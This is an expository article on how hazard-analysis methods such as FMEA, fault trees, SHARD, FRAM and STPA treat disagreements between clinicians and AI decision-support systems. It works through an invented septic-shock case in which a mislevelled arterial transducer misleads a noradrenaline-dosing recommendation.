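# Conflicting Actions by Clinicians and AI Decision Support: How Safety Analysis Treats Them

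## When a clinician and a decision-support system disagree

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician an alert, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Hospitals use these systems to check prescriptions, estimate risks and, more recently, suggest treatment. A conflict occurs when the software and the clinician call for incompatible actions on the same patient at the same time, for example when the software recommends raising a drug's dose and the clinician decides to lower it. A clinician who then acts against the recommendation overrides it. Safety engineers try to work out in advance how a system could injure someone. Conflicts are hard to analyze this way because they can arise while every part of the system works as intended, and because they may protect the patient as easily as endanger them.

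### From alerts to treatment recommendations

The review *An overview of clinical decision support systems* dates the first computer-based systems to the 1970s, when they were slow, connected poorly to other hospital software and were rarely used outside academic settings. The review defines a traditional system as one that matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised knowledge base and presents the result to the clinician, who decides. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), a British white paper on clinicians and AI tools, describes how the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s did this with "if-then" rules that their builders took from human experts.

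Rules of this kind still check prescriptions. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department where doctors see a line of text before confirming an order if it conflicts with the patient's age, allergies or pregnancy, with another drug, or with the usual dose. The hospital switched suppliers for the underlying rules, and the new product covered fewer medicines and, unlike the old one, had no alerts for duplicate prescriptions. Whether doctors see a conflict at all can therefore depend on which product the hospital buys.

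Other systems learn from records of past patients, a distinction made in *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Early ones mostly made forecasts, which leave the choice of action to the clinician. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes how Celi and colleagues used the records of 3,014 intensive-care patients on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to predict from the first 24 hours how much fluid each would need on the second day, with 77.8% accuracy.

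Later systems recommend an action. One study, OVISS, used reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of decisions that leads to the best-scored outcomes, to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin as a second vasopressor. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, urges caution about the result. In pooled trials of vasopressin-type drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The trials are therefore compatible with no benefit, and OVISS showed a larger benefit than they would suggest. The rule may still be right, since timing could matter in ways the trials missed, but a clinician who departs from it is not contradicting settled medicine. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* counts the choice of vasopressor among the few early decisions that clinicians make hourly and that have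 no clear evidence-based answer.

What the system displays also affects whether a disagreement is visible. Lawton and colleagues compared six ways of supporting a decision, one of them without AI, in simulated consultations with actors as patients. Diabetes specialists decided whether to start insulin, and obstetricians decided whether to advise a caesarean. The clinicians generally preferred a version that displayed relevant facts and risk figures but made no recommendation. Strictly speaking, a risk figure alone cannot conflict with an order, because it doesn't call for any action. The clinician may still have misjudged the risk, or the figure may be wrong, but there is no opposing recommendation to reveal the difference.

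### Advisory systems and systems that act

In an advisory system, only the clinician's order reaches the patient. In this model, which Lawton and colleagues call the prevalent one, the tool calculates a course of treatment from electronic data, and the clinician talks with the patient and decides whether to follow that course. Any conflict is between a recommendation and an order. A bad recommendation can hurt the patient only through the clinician, for instance by changing her mind or taking up her time.

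American law relies on this arrangement. A 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software should enable the professional to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. This condition assumes that the clinician has the time and information to do so.

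An acting system changes the treatment directly. An automated infusion pump might read the patient's blood pressure and adjust the flow of a drug without waiting for an order. Researchers have already tried automated control for fluids and blood pressure in sepsis, according to the review of fluid management that describes Celi's forecasts. Suppose the clinician turns the pump's rate down, and a minute later the software recalculates from the same pressure reading and turns it up again. Depending on the design, the pump may follow the most recent command, or a manual setting may lock the software out until someone releases it. A clinician who recognizes a wrong recommendation from an advisory system can simply ignore it, but with an acting system she must also stop the machine from carrying it out.

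The distinction between systems that advise and systems that act is less firm in practice than on paper. If a clinician confirms every recommendation without checking it, an advisory system is in effect acting on its own. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence, makes this more likely.

### Where conflicts come from

Philosophers of medicine often define conflict more broadly. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) applies the word to any mismatch between the diagnosis a physician expected and the one the system produced. Defining conflict more narrowly, by actions, is more useful for a safety analysis. Two different diagnoses can lead to the same prescription, so the patient gets the same treatment whichever diagnosis was right. A clinician and a system can also reach the same diagnosis but recommend opposite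 treatments.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) works through a case of that second sort, drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease arrives with sudden shortness of breath. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. A hypothetical decision-support system recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, a drug that keeps clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. The physician, Dr Parker, would give no drug and watch the patient closely, and guidelines do not settle which choice is right.

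A clinician and the software may disagree because they have different data. The software has the scan and perhaps the patient's record. Dr Parker can also see that the patient is stable, and she has heard that he worries about bleeding because of earlier bad experiences with the drug.

Even if the software has all of this information too, it can weigh the history of bleeding differently from the clinician. Every treatment for this patient carries some risk, and Pozzi and colleagues argue that conflicts are inevitable where there is no objective baseline for how much risk is acceptable.

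A clinician and a system can also disagree because their goals differ. In the clot case both courses are cautious, but the full dose guards against another clot while close monitoring guards against a bleed. Sepsis care offers a clearer example. The usual target for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, is at least 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), as ICU Management & Practice (2026) reports from the current international guidelines. CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* (2026) reports that the same guidelines set a lower target of 60 to 65 mmHg for older patients. If an 80-year-old's pressure is 62 mmHg, software that uses the general target will recommend raising the drug dose, while a clinician who uses the lower one will leave it unchanged, even though there is no disagreement about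 the facts.

It helps to know which of these conflicts is occurring, because repeating a measurement may resolve a conflict over data, but no measurement will resolve one over goals.

### Why a conflict is not an error

Kempt and colleagues use three breast-cancer patients to distinguish three kinds of disagreement. In the first, the physician makes a mistake. She copies the treatment history incorrectly, and the software, which has the correct history, contradicts her plan. In the second, the software malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. In the third, the physician finds no cancer and the software finds early-stage cancer, but she can see how the evidence might support either answer, and there may be no error on either side. Where there is an error, Kempt and colleagues advise following the side that is free of it. This advice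 is sound, but in practice all three cases begin the same way, with a physician and software that disagree.

Overriding the system protects the patient if the recommendation was bad and harms the patient if it was good, so we can't tell from the override alone whether the clinician was right. Pozzi and colleagues have to take their example of a wrong override from outside medicine. At Alton Towers, a person overruled the computerised safety system of the Smiler rollercoaster, and five people were seriously injured. They note that hardly anyone has documented similar incidents with medical AI. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such overrides are rare, because a patient who does badly after one may look like any other patient who did badly.

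Overrides are also not always clear-cut. Dr Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulant, which neither she nor the software first proposed. Clinicians often adopt only part of a recommendation, and Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, criticise experiments that miss this by recording only acceptance or rejection. Lawton and colleagues expect few outputs to be obviously wrong, so a clinician will more often be rejecting advice she considers defensible but second-best.

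A decision can also be unsafe when the clinician and the software agree. They can be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement then makes the clinician more confident in a bad decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, call this false confirmation. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss these cases.

### A patient on noradrenaline

A hypothetical patient has septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation fails. His blood vessels widen, his blood pressure drops, and his organs may get too little blood. He receives noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), which the 2026 guidelines recommend as the first vasopressor, according to *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine*. Too little of the drug leaves his blood pressure low, but too much is also dangerous. Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026), in *Optimizing Timing and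 Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, list heart rhythm disturbances and ischaemia (a shortage of blood in the tissues) among the events that accompany excessive exposure.

| The invented case | |
|---|---|
| Present dose of noradrenaline | 0.20 micrograms per kg per minute |
| Target mean pressure | 65 mmHg |
| Pressure on the monitor | 55 mmHg |
| Pressure by arm cuff | 75 mmHg |
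| True pressure | 75 mmHg |
| The system recommends | 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute |
| The clinician orders | 0.10 micrograms per kg per minute |

The monitor is wrong because somebody has lowered the bed. A catheter in the patient's artery connects through fluid-filled tubing to a transducer, which turns pressure into an electrical signal and has to sit level with the heart. This transducer hangs on a pole, so it stayed at the same height when the bed went down. A transducer above the heart gives a reading that is too low by 7.5 mmHg for every 10 cm, according to *Should I Target the Blood Pressure from the Arterial Line* (Zamith, Walker and colleagues, 2025). Lowering the bed by about 27 cm would therefore cause an error of 20 mmHg.

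That error is large, but its mechanism is ordinary. *Errors in pressure measurements due to changes in pressure transducer levels* followed 22 heart-surgery patients whose transducers sat on the operating table, not on a separate pole. It found levelling errors of at least 3 mmHg at 46.0% of data points and at least 5 mmHg at 18.7%. In the survey *INPRESS*, 77% of respondents recognised that height changes the reading, but only 36.1% could identify the correct reference level. *A Low-power wearable acoustic device for accurate invasive arterial pressure monitoring* reports an experiment that deliberately created nearly the same situation, with one transducer taped to the patient's chest and another left on the pole.

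The software has only the reading of 55, which makes a higher dose a reasonable recommendation. A dose of 0.30 would bring the patient into the range (0.25 to 0.5) where some clinicians also add vasopressin. The clinician has taken a cuff reading of 75 and halves the dose. They disagree because they are using different data, and she is right to lower the dose, though the case doesn't establish that she should halve it.

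The example assumes that the clinician is right. Cuffs can also be wrong, and Zamith and colleagues warn against trusting a reassuring cuff reading when the arterial line is working properly and shows low pressure. They cite a study of patients with low blood pressure in which cuffs read 13 mmHg too high on average and 64% of cuff measurements missed a mean pressure below 60. By contrast, a large database study of septic patients found that cuffs read about 6 mmHg too low. If the transducer had been level and the true pressure 55, the clinician would have seen the same two readings, and her order would have been dangerous. Averaging the readings gives 65, exactly on target, but Zamith and colleagues advise against averaging because it can hide a pressure that really is low.

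### Hazard, harm and failure

Safety engineers use "harm" and "hazard" in stricter senses than everyday speech does. Harm is an injury, in this case a dangerous heart rhythm or kidney failure from lack of blood flow. A hazard is a state of the care process that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. It is a hazard if the patient is receiving more or less noradrenaline than his blood pressure requires. Many patients pass through such a state unhurt, so analysts look for hazards instead of waiting for injuries.

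A failure is narrower than either and occurs when a component stops doing what its makers designed it to do, as when a pump jams or a transducer breaks. Nothing in the noradrenaline case has failed in this sense. The transducer correctly measures the pressure at the height where it hangs, and the software calculates correctly from what it receives. The fault is in how the parts are arranged, with the transducer 27 cm too high.

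The conflict is distinct from the hazard. In the advisory version, the conflict helps the patient, because the clinician's order keeps the dose from rising. Without the cuff reading, she might well have looked at the 55 and ordered 0.30 herself, and the hazard would have existed without any conflict. If the software is connected directly to the pump, the hazard can return even after her order, when the next calculation raises the dose again.

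A hazard analysis is a systematic search for a system's hazards and how they could arise, so that designers and hospitals can remove or control them. Its results feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Because the argument covers the setting as well as the software, a safety case for the noradrenaline system would need evidence that wards re-level the transducer whenever they move the bed. Testing the software on recorded data could not provide that evidence.

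## Guideword and failure-based analyses

The established methods of hazard analysis all compare what a part, a message or a task is supposed to do with the ways it might go wrong. The analyst then traces how each deviation would affect the patient. This works well for a jammed pump, but it is less obvious what the analyst should record in the noradrenaline case, where the software and the clinician each reason correctly from different readings (55 and 75 mmHg).

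### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components and the ways each could fail, or failure modes. For each failure mode, she works out the effects on neighbouring components and on the patient, the likely causes, and whether anyone would notice in time. In many versions, she also scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, typically from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

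In the noradrenaline case, one failure mode of the pressure transducer is "reads too low". The effect is a recommendation to raise a dose that is already high enough. A careful analyst would list "transducer above the heart" among the causes, even though a misplaced transducer isn't broken. So FMEA can cover the false reading, as long as the analyst counts a wrong output as a failure whatever its cause.

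The disagreement is harder to assign to either the software or the clinician. If the analyst enters it under the software, as "recommends a higher dose when the clinician orders a lower one", she will find no cause inside the software, because it did what its designers intended. If she enters it under the clinician, as "orders the opposite of the recommendation", she records a failure when the clinician's order actually kept the patient from an overdose.

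Each row of an FMEA table covers a single component, so the table has no row for a disagreement between the clinician and the AI. The analyst can't score the disagreement's severity either, because the same two readings can occur with a patient whom the override helps or one whom it endangers.

### Fault trees

In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with one unwanted event, called the top event, and tracing back to the combinations of events that could produce it. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen together. She stops at basic events, which she doesn't break down further. From the finished tree she can read off the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event.

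Here is a small tree for the advisory version of the noradrenaline system:

- The patient receives too much noradrenaline (OR)
  - The pump delivers more than the clinician ordered
  - The clinician raises the dose because of a false reading (AND)
    - The monitor reads too low
    - The clinician accepts the recommendation

This tree has two minimal cut sets. The pump can cause an overdose on its own, but a low reading causes one only if the clinician also accepts the recommendation. In the invented case, the monitor reads too low but the clinician rejects the recommendation, so the AND gate has only one of its two inputs, and the conflict appears in the tree as an event that did not occur.

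In a fault tree for too little noradrenaline, one cut set is that the cuff reads too high and the clinician overrides the recommendation because of that reading. The override contributes to the harm here, although it protects the patient in the overdose tree.

Putting the two together makes the difficulty precise. Let L mean that the monitor reads too low, H that the cuff reads too high, and O that the clinician overrides the recommendation and lowers the dose. Assume she otherwise accepts it. Leaving pump faults aside, the patient ends up on the wrong dose if

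(L and not O) or (H and O).

The override, O, appears in the formula once as itself and once negated. In an ordinary fault tree, preventing a basic event can never cause the system to fail, so every basic event is a reasonable target for prevention. This tree lacks that property, and engineers call such trees non-coherent. Persuading clinicians to override less often would prevent some underdoses but cause some overdoses, and the formula gives no reason to treat either O or its absence as the failure.

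The clinician and the software can also both be wrong. If the true pressure is 65 mmHg, the monitor reads 10 mmHg too low and the cuff 10 mmHg too high. L and H then both hold, and the formula is true whatever the clinician does. The patient is exactly on target and should stay on his current dose, which neither the clinician nor the software proposed.

If the software controls the pump directly, the analyst has to replace "the clinician accepts the recommendation" with "the software keeps control of the pump", because the clinician's disagreement alone no longer prevents the overdose.

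Analysts can give the basic events probabilities and multiply them at an AND gate, but only if the events are independent. Fault trees are also useful for events that contribute to many hazards. Habli, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Development and piloting of a software tool*, recommend them for a complete loss of IT or a shortage of clinical staff, which they prefer not to list as separate hazards.

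### Guidewords and flows of information

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where analysts follow the flow of chemicals through a plant (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021, *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*). They apply a list of short guidewords, such as "too much", to each flow and discuss what each deviation would mean, what could cause it and whether it could hurt anyone.

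Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) carries the idea over to flows of information. Its guidewords are omission, commission (doing something that nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. Analysts often begin with the last step of a process and work backwards. Applied to the pressure reading that the monitor sends to the software, the guideword "incorrect" gives a row like this:

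| SHARD column | Entry for the noradrenaline case |
|---|---|
| Guideword | Incorrect |
| Deviation | The reading is 20 mmHg below the true pressure |
| Possible causes | The transducer is 27 cm too high because someone lowered the bed |
| Effects | The software recommends 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute; the patient gets too much if the clinician accepts |
| Detection and protection | A cuff measurement; re-levelling after every bed movement |
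| Design recommendation | Require a level check before the software can recommend a higher dose |

The row is useful because it leads to a specific design change, and nobody had to decide whether the transducer had failed. Its quality depends on the analysts knowing how the ward sets up its equipment. A team that pictured the transducer taped to the patient's chest would not have written this row. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies SHARD to a robot that assists with breast imaging, the analysis can lose much of its value if the real system differs from the design or from the analysts' understanding of it.

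The guideword "incorrect" is ambiguous when applied to the clinician's order to the pump. SHARD defines a deviation as a departure from what someone intended, and here there are two competing intentions. Analysts could treat her order of 0.10 as a deviation from the software's recommendation, or the recommendation as a deviation from her plan. They could avoid this choice by measuring both against the dose the patient needs, but they would then have to know his true pressure, and the clinician's assessment of it differs from the software's.

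### The beta-blocker study

Jia and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a study of beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Patients who took them before chest surgery should continue afterwards, because stopping raises the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Patients can't swallow tablets after their oesophagus is removed, so staff have to use a feeding tube or an intravenous drug. Common beta-blockers such as bisoprolol have no intravenous form.

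The team drew a flowchart of the decisions that doctors, pharmacists and nurses make, and applied the SHARD guidewords to it. With advice from medical experts, they identified five hazards: no beta-blocker, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, too little and too much. They dropped "early" and "late" because any harm from bad timing would already count as too little or too much.

One listed cause of "no beta-blocker" is that the patient's blood pressure is low, perhaps because of an epidural (pain relief through a catheter near the spine), and the nurse decides not to give the drug. This is a conflict between two people, the doctor who ordered the drug and the nurse who withholds it. Under the guideword, the nurse's decision counts as an omission, as does a missed dose on an understaffed ward. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an omission may be appropriate, because a beta-blocker can lower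 the patient's blood pressure further.

The table also includes decision support in two columns. It lists a bad recommendation from the electronic patient record as a possible cause of a wrong dose, and the record's order-entry function as a possible protection against one. No row covers a clinician who rejects a good recommendation from the record.

The team then checked part of the experts' analysis against 7,202 hospital encounters from MIMIC-III, an American intensive-care database. They ran an algorithm on these records to learn a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables are statistically linked. The check covered only the missing-drug hazard and two of its suspected causes, low blood pressure and epidurals, because the database didn't record factors such as staffing or pump faults.

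Low blood pressure was associated with withholding beta-blockers. Among patients who had taken beta-blockers before chest surgery, the estimated probability of getting one afterwards was 45% with normal pressure and 24% with low pressure. The network gave less support to the experts' expectation about epidurals, since it showed no direct link between epidurals and low pressure.

To find out why, the team traced the order of events for 141 patients with epidurals. Low blood pressure came directly after the epidural 88 times. The network had probably missed the link because it used only one pressure reading, the first after 6 a.m. on the day after surgery. These patients had also had either chest surgery or earlier beta-blockers, but never both, so the usual reason for continuing the drug didn't apply to them. Jia and colleagues concluded that low pressure affected whether patients got the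 drug, but that epidurals were not the reason in this data set. The group was small and unusual, so the experts may still be right about other patients.

The network also estimated the probability of atrial fibrillation at 60% without a beta-blocker after surgery and 49% with one. Jia and colleagues treat the difference as a benefit of the drug. That interpretation is too strong for this kind of data, because patients whose nurses withhold the drug tend to have low blood pressure and may already be sicker. The team acknowledges that some patients may have had atrial fibrillation before the operation. The network was also a weak predictor, identifying only 6% of the patients who had the condition.

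None of this establishes whether the nurses were right to withhold the drug. The safety case that Jia and colleagues sketch treats "nurse doesn't administer because of low blood pressure" as something to control, and they expect an effective control to weaken the link between low blood pressure and withholding. A rule that made nurses give the drug whatever the patient's blood pressure would weaken that link, but it would prevent appropriate omissions as well as mistaken ones.

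### "Conflict" as a guideword

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) apply HAZOP to a model of responsibilities, a diagram that links people, institutions and software to the tasks each performs and to the data or documents those tasks produce. Their guidewords include "overloaded", for someone with too many tasks, and "duplicated/conflict", for two parties who do the same or similar work and may contradict each other.

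The researchers tried the method on a tool they were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The tool gives the clinician this prediction during a consultation as a second opinion, which the clinician can disregard. A conflict over actions can arise when the tool predicts a high risk, which would normally call for treatment, but the clinician sees no need for any.

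The published extract of the analysis has two rows marked "Conflict". One covers a wrong prediction that affects the clinician's decision, and the other covers a correct prediction that contradicts the clinician. Both rows list the same mitigations: use the tool's explanation, follow the patient's progress to assess the tool over time, and "prioritise clinical expertise".

Prioritising clinical expertise makes sense when the prediction is wrong, but it can also preserve a clinician's error. If the tool correctly reports a high risk of a heart attack and the clinician judges the risk low, deferring to her may leave the patient untreated. When the risk can only be rated high or low, either the clinician or the tool must be right in any disagreement, so always deferring to the clinician gives the wrong answer whenever they disagree and the tool is right.

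Such a rule may still be the better of two crude options. Suppose the clinician and the tool disagree in 100 cases, and the clinician is right in 70. Always deferring to her leaves 30 wrong assessments, while always following the tool leaves 70. But the choice also depends on how much harm each error does. If the clinician's 30 errors are missed high-risk patients and the tool's 70 are false alarms, following the tool does less harm when missing a high-risk patient is more than about 2.3 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily.

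Ryan and colleagues could hardly have given the two rows different mitigations, because nobody in the consulting room knows which row applies. The clinician may also have a good reason to depart from a correct prediction, such as the patient's preference for another treatment. Evidence about who is right would help. The tool's explanation lists the facts about the patient that most influenced the prediction, but Ryan and colleagues note that some facts can carry similar weight whether the prediction is high or low. Following patients over time gives better evidence, but it arrives too late for the patient in question. It is also hard to interpret, because a high-risk patient who gets treatment and stays well looks like a false alarm.

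Both rows are also oddly placed under the developer's task of training and assuring the AI. That is reasonable when the prediction is wrong, but when it is correct, the table still lists the developer's work as the source of the issue even though that work succeeded. Even with a guideword for conflict, the analysts had to attach the conflict to somebody's task.

Ryan and colleagues caution that most of their own mitigations give the clinician more to do, such as weighing the explanation and discussing the prediction with the patient, which could overload her and lengthen consultations. They suggest that the tool may have increased her burden of risk instead of reducing it. They also worry that she could become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for outputs she didn't produce and may not fully understand.

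*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later white paper on the same tool by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, reports that the training data held about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of values were missing for the more deprived group, against about 5% for the others. A clinician who knows this has a specific reason to question the tool when it contradicts her about a patient from a deprived area. She has no similar figures for her own errors, so the information helps her find wrong predictions but not cases where she should defer to the tool. The white paper reports positive feedback from experts, but no trial of the method on a real safety case.

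### Three analyses of an infusion pump

Jia and colleagues describe the SAM project at York as an effort to automate cross-checks on intravenous medication. The project examined an AI-based infusion pump with three methods. Two focus on the people who use the pump, and the third is a hazard analysis based on Britain's National Health Service (NHS) standards. The noradrenaline case shows how much of a conflict between clinician and AI each method can represent.

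SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, classifies possible human errors task by task. The analyst breaks the work into small steps, classifies each step by type (an action or a check, for example), and considers which errors are credible for that type, their consequences and the chances of recovery. In the noradrenaline case, she would immediately identify the failure to re-level the transducer. She would find no error in the clinician's cuff check, and she couldn't classify the choice of dose without knowing which reading to believe. SHERPA would therefore identify the slip that led to the conflict but would be of little help in analysing the conflict itself.

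Habli and colleagues provide a software toolset for hazard analyses that follow the NHS standards. They require a hazard to have a clear effect on patient care, so a wrong prescription counts as a hazard but a power cut does not. Each entry combines a type of hazard with a clinical setting, a step in the patient's care and a function of the software. For the noradrenaline system, an entry could combine a wrong dose with intensive care, vasopressor adjustment and the recommendation function.

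The analyst then draws a bow-tie diagram, with the causes to the left of the hazard, the possible harm to the right, and controls on both sides. A conflict can help or harm the patient, so it doesn't qualify as a hazard here. It must go on the left, as a cause when the override is wrong and as a control when it is right. When the team tried the toolset on electronic prescribing in three hospitals, they found it difficult to identify hazards consistently, even without having to classify conflicts.

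The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variation in one activity spreads to others, so it doesn't depend on errors. The analyst first describes each activity by its inputs, outputs and preconditions, the resources and time it needs, and what controls it. For example, a clinician might lower a bed and re-level the transducer a few minutes later because another patient needed attention. Both actions are ordinary work, but until the transducer is re-levelled, one precondition of the pressure measurement isn't met. The software then works from a false reading, and the clinician, who happens to have used a cuff, disagrees with the software.

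Of the methods described so far, FRAM explains most naturally how this conflict arises, because it doesn't require anyone to have failed. But it doesn't determine which command should reach the pump. To decide that, the analyst has to examine the commands and the conditions under which each would be unsafe, as in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

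## Analysing the clinician and the system as two controllers

STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller is a person or machine that acts to influence a process, and it needs feedback about the state of the process to choose the right actions. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* assumes that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. The noradrenaline case fits this description.

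### The four steps

This section uses the definitions that Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) set out in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* for an analysis of decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes that the people involved are unwilling to accept, such as a patient's death or serious injury. The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to those losses. The analysis of the noradrenaline system needs only one hazard, a dose that is too high or too low for the patient.

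Next she draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and where each controller gets its information. In the advisory version, the clinician sets the pump and the pump doses the patient. The software and the clinician both get the transducer's reading, but only the clinician gets the cuff reading. The software sends its recommendation to the clinician. In the acting version, it also sends commands to the pump, which then has two controllers.

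In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. Each consists of a controller, an action, a way of getting the action wrong, and the context that makes this hazardous, as in "The clinician lowers the dose when the true pressure is below target." The analyst works through four ways of getting an action wrong, and can also treat the system's recommendation as a control action.

| Way of going wrong | The clinician's order | The system's recommendation |
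|---|---|---|
| Not given | She orders no increase when the true pressure is below target | It recommends no increase when the true pressure is below target |
| Given | She orders an increase when the true pressure is above target | It recommends an increase when the true pressure is above target |
| Too early, too late or out of order | She raises the dose before anyone has re-levelled the transducer | It recommends an increase after the pressure has already recovered |
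| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | She keeps the higher dose running after the pressure has recovered | Applies only to the acting version, where the software keeps the pump at the higher rate |

Specifying the context removes the difficulty with the guideword "incorrect", because the analyst compares both the clinician's order and the system's recommendation with the patient's true pressure. She does not need to know any particular patient's pressure, since she is only stating a condition. She can then treat an override as unsafe in one context and safe in another, without classifying overrides as a group.

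In the last step she writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not take effect. Thomas and colleagues sort them into four classes. For a patient who gets too much noradrenaline, they could look like this:

- Controller: the clinician has both readings but follows the recommendation out of habit.
- Feedback: the transducer hangs 27 cm too high and nobody takes a cuff reading.
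- Control path: the clinician orders 0.10, but the software in the acting version resets the pump to 0.30.
- Controlled process: the pump delivers what she ordered, but the patient's blood vessels respond more strongly than she expected.

### How two process models produce a conflict

A controller's process model is its representation of the current state of the patient and the equipment. The clinician's model is a belief, and the software's is a set of stored values. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) distinguishes the process model from the control algorithm, which determines the controller's action based on that model.

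In the noradrenaline case, the software's process model has the pressure at 55 mmHg and the clinician's has it at 75. Their control algorithms are the same for this patient, since both call for a higher dose below 65 and a lower one well above it. If both worked from the same reading, the conflict would disappear. In the case of the 80-year-old whose pressure is 62 mmHg, the process models match but the control algorithms differ, because the software and the clinician use different targets.

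Each controller also needs an accurate model of the other. The standard STPA diagram of causes in Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2017) includes "conflicting control actions" and missing or wrong communication with another controller. The clinician may not know that the software has no cuff reading. In the acting version, she may also expect her manual setting to hold when the software is about to replace it.

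These causes suggest changes beyond a level check on the transducer. The software could accept cuff readings and withhold any recommendation to raise the dose while they differ widely from the transducer readings. This comparison could reveal causes of a false reading that a level check does not address, such as a blocked catheter. The screen could also show which reading the recommendation is based on and who controls the pump.

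Standard STPA therefore does cover conflict, but late in the analysis, as one possible cause of an unsafe control action. A count of the possible cases shows why this is sensible.

### Eight combinations

Suppose the patient's true blood pressure is either 55, in which case he needs more noradrenaline, or 75, in which case he needs less. The system recommends raising or lowering the dose, and the clinician orders one or the other. In the advisory version, only the clinician's order reaches the pump.

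| True pressure | System recommends | Clinician orders | Conflict | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Raise | Raise | No | Dose moves the right way |
| 55 | Raise | Lower | Yes | Harmful |
| 55 | Lower | Raise | Yes | Dose moves the right way |
| 55 | Lower | Lower | No | Harmful |
| 75 | Raise | Raise | No | Harmful |
| 75 | Raise | Lower | Yes | Dose moves the right way |
| 75 | Lower | Raise | Yes | Harmful |
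| 75 | Lower | Lower | No | Dose moves the right way |

"Harmful" here means that the dose moves the wrong way, although strictly that is a hazard rather than a harm. Four of the eight combinations are harmful, and two of those involve no conflict. In one, the noradrenaline case without the cuff reading, the clinician and the software both raise the dose. In the other, the transducer hangs below the heart and reads too high, so they both lower a dose that the patient needs.

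An analyst who searched only for conflicts would miss half the harmful combinations and include two harmless ones, one of which is the original case.

The table lists which combinations can occur but not how often, so half the combinations may account for more or less than half the harm. Suppose a hospital has 40 wrong doses in a year. If its clinicians check every recommendation carefully, perhaps 4 of the wrong doses will come from shared mistakes and 36 from mistaken overrides. If the clinicians accept nearly every recommendation, the numbers could be reversed.

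Giving the software priority would not remove the shared mistakes either. If the pump follows the software whenever the two disagree, the harmful conflicts are those in which the clinician is right. The two harmful combinations without a conflict remain, because a rule about who prevails only affects cases in which the clinician and the software disagree.

The unsafe control actions in the earlier table cover all four harmful combinations. For example, "The clinician raises the dose when the true pressure is above target" applies whatever the software recommended. The eight combinations leave out keeping the dose unchanged, which would be right for a patient whose pressure is exactly 65, and they ignore the size and timing of each change.

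### Over-reliance and rejection in computer-aided diagnosis

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that helps clinicians tell healthy from diseased cases in medical images. It covers five control actions: the software gives a diagnosis and explains it, and the clinician asks for clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision. From these it derives 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios.

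The list of unsafe control actions includes clinicians relying on the output without checking the reasoning behind it. It also includes the opposite mistake, disregarding the system's recommendations entirely, which Hagiwara and colleagues call algorithm aversion. Many discussions of automation bias consider only over-reliance. An analysis that did the same would tend to produce safeguards that make clinicians more suspicious of the system, which could increase the number of mistaken overrides.

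Hagiwara and colleagues deliberately left data quality, the imaging equipment and faults in the algorithm out of their analysis. An analysis of the noradrenaline system with the same boundary would exclude the badly placed transducer. It could still show that the clinician accepts recommendations too readily, but not why the recommendation was wrong.

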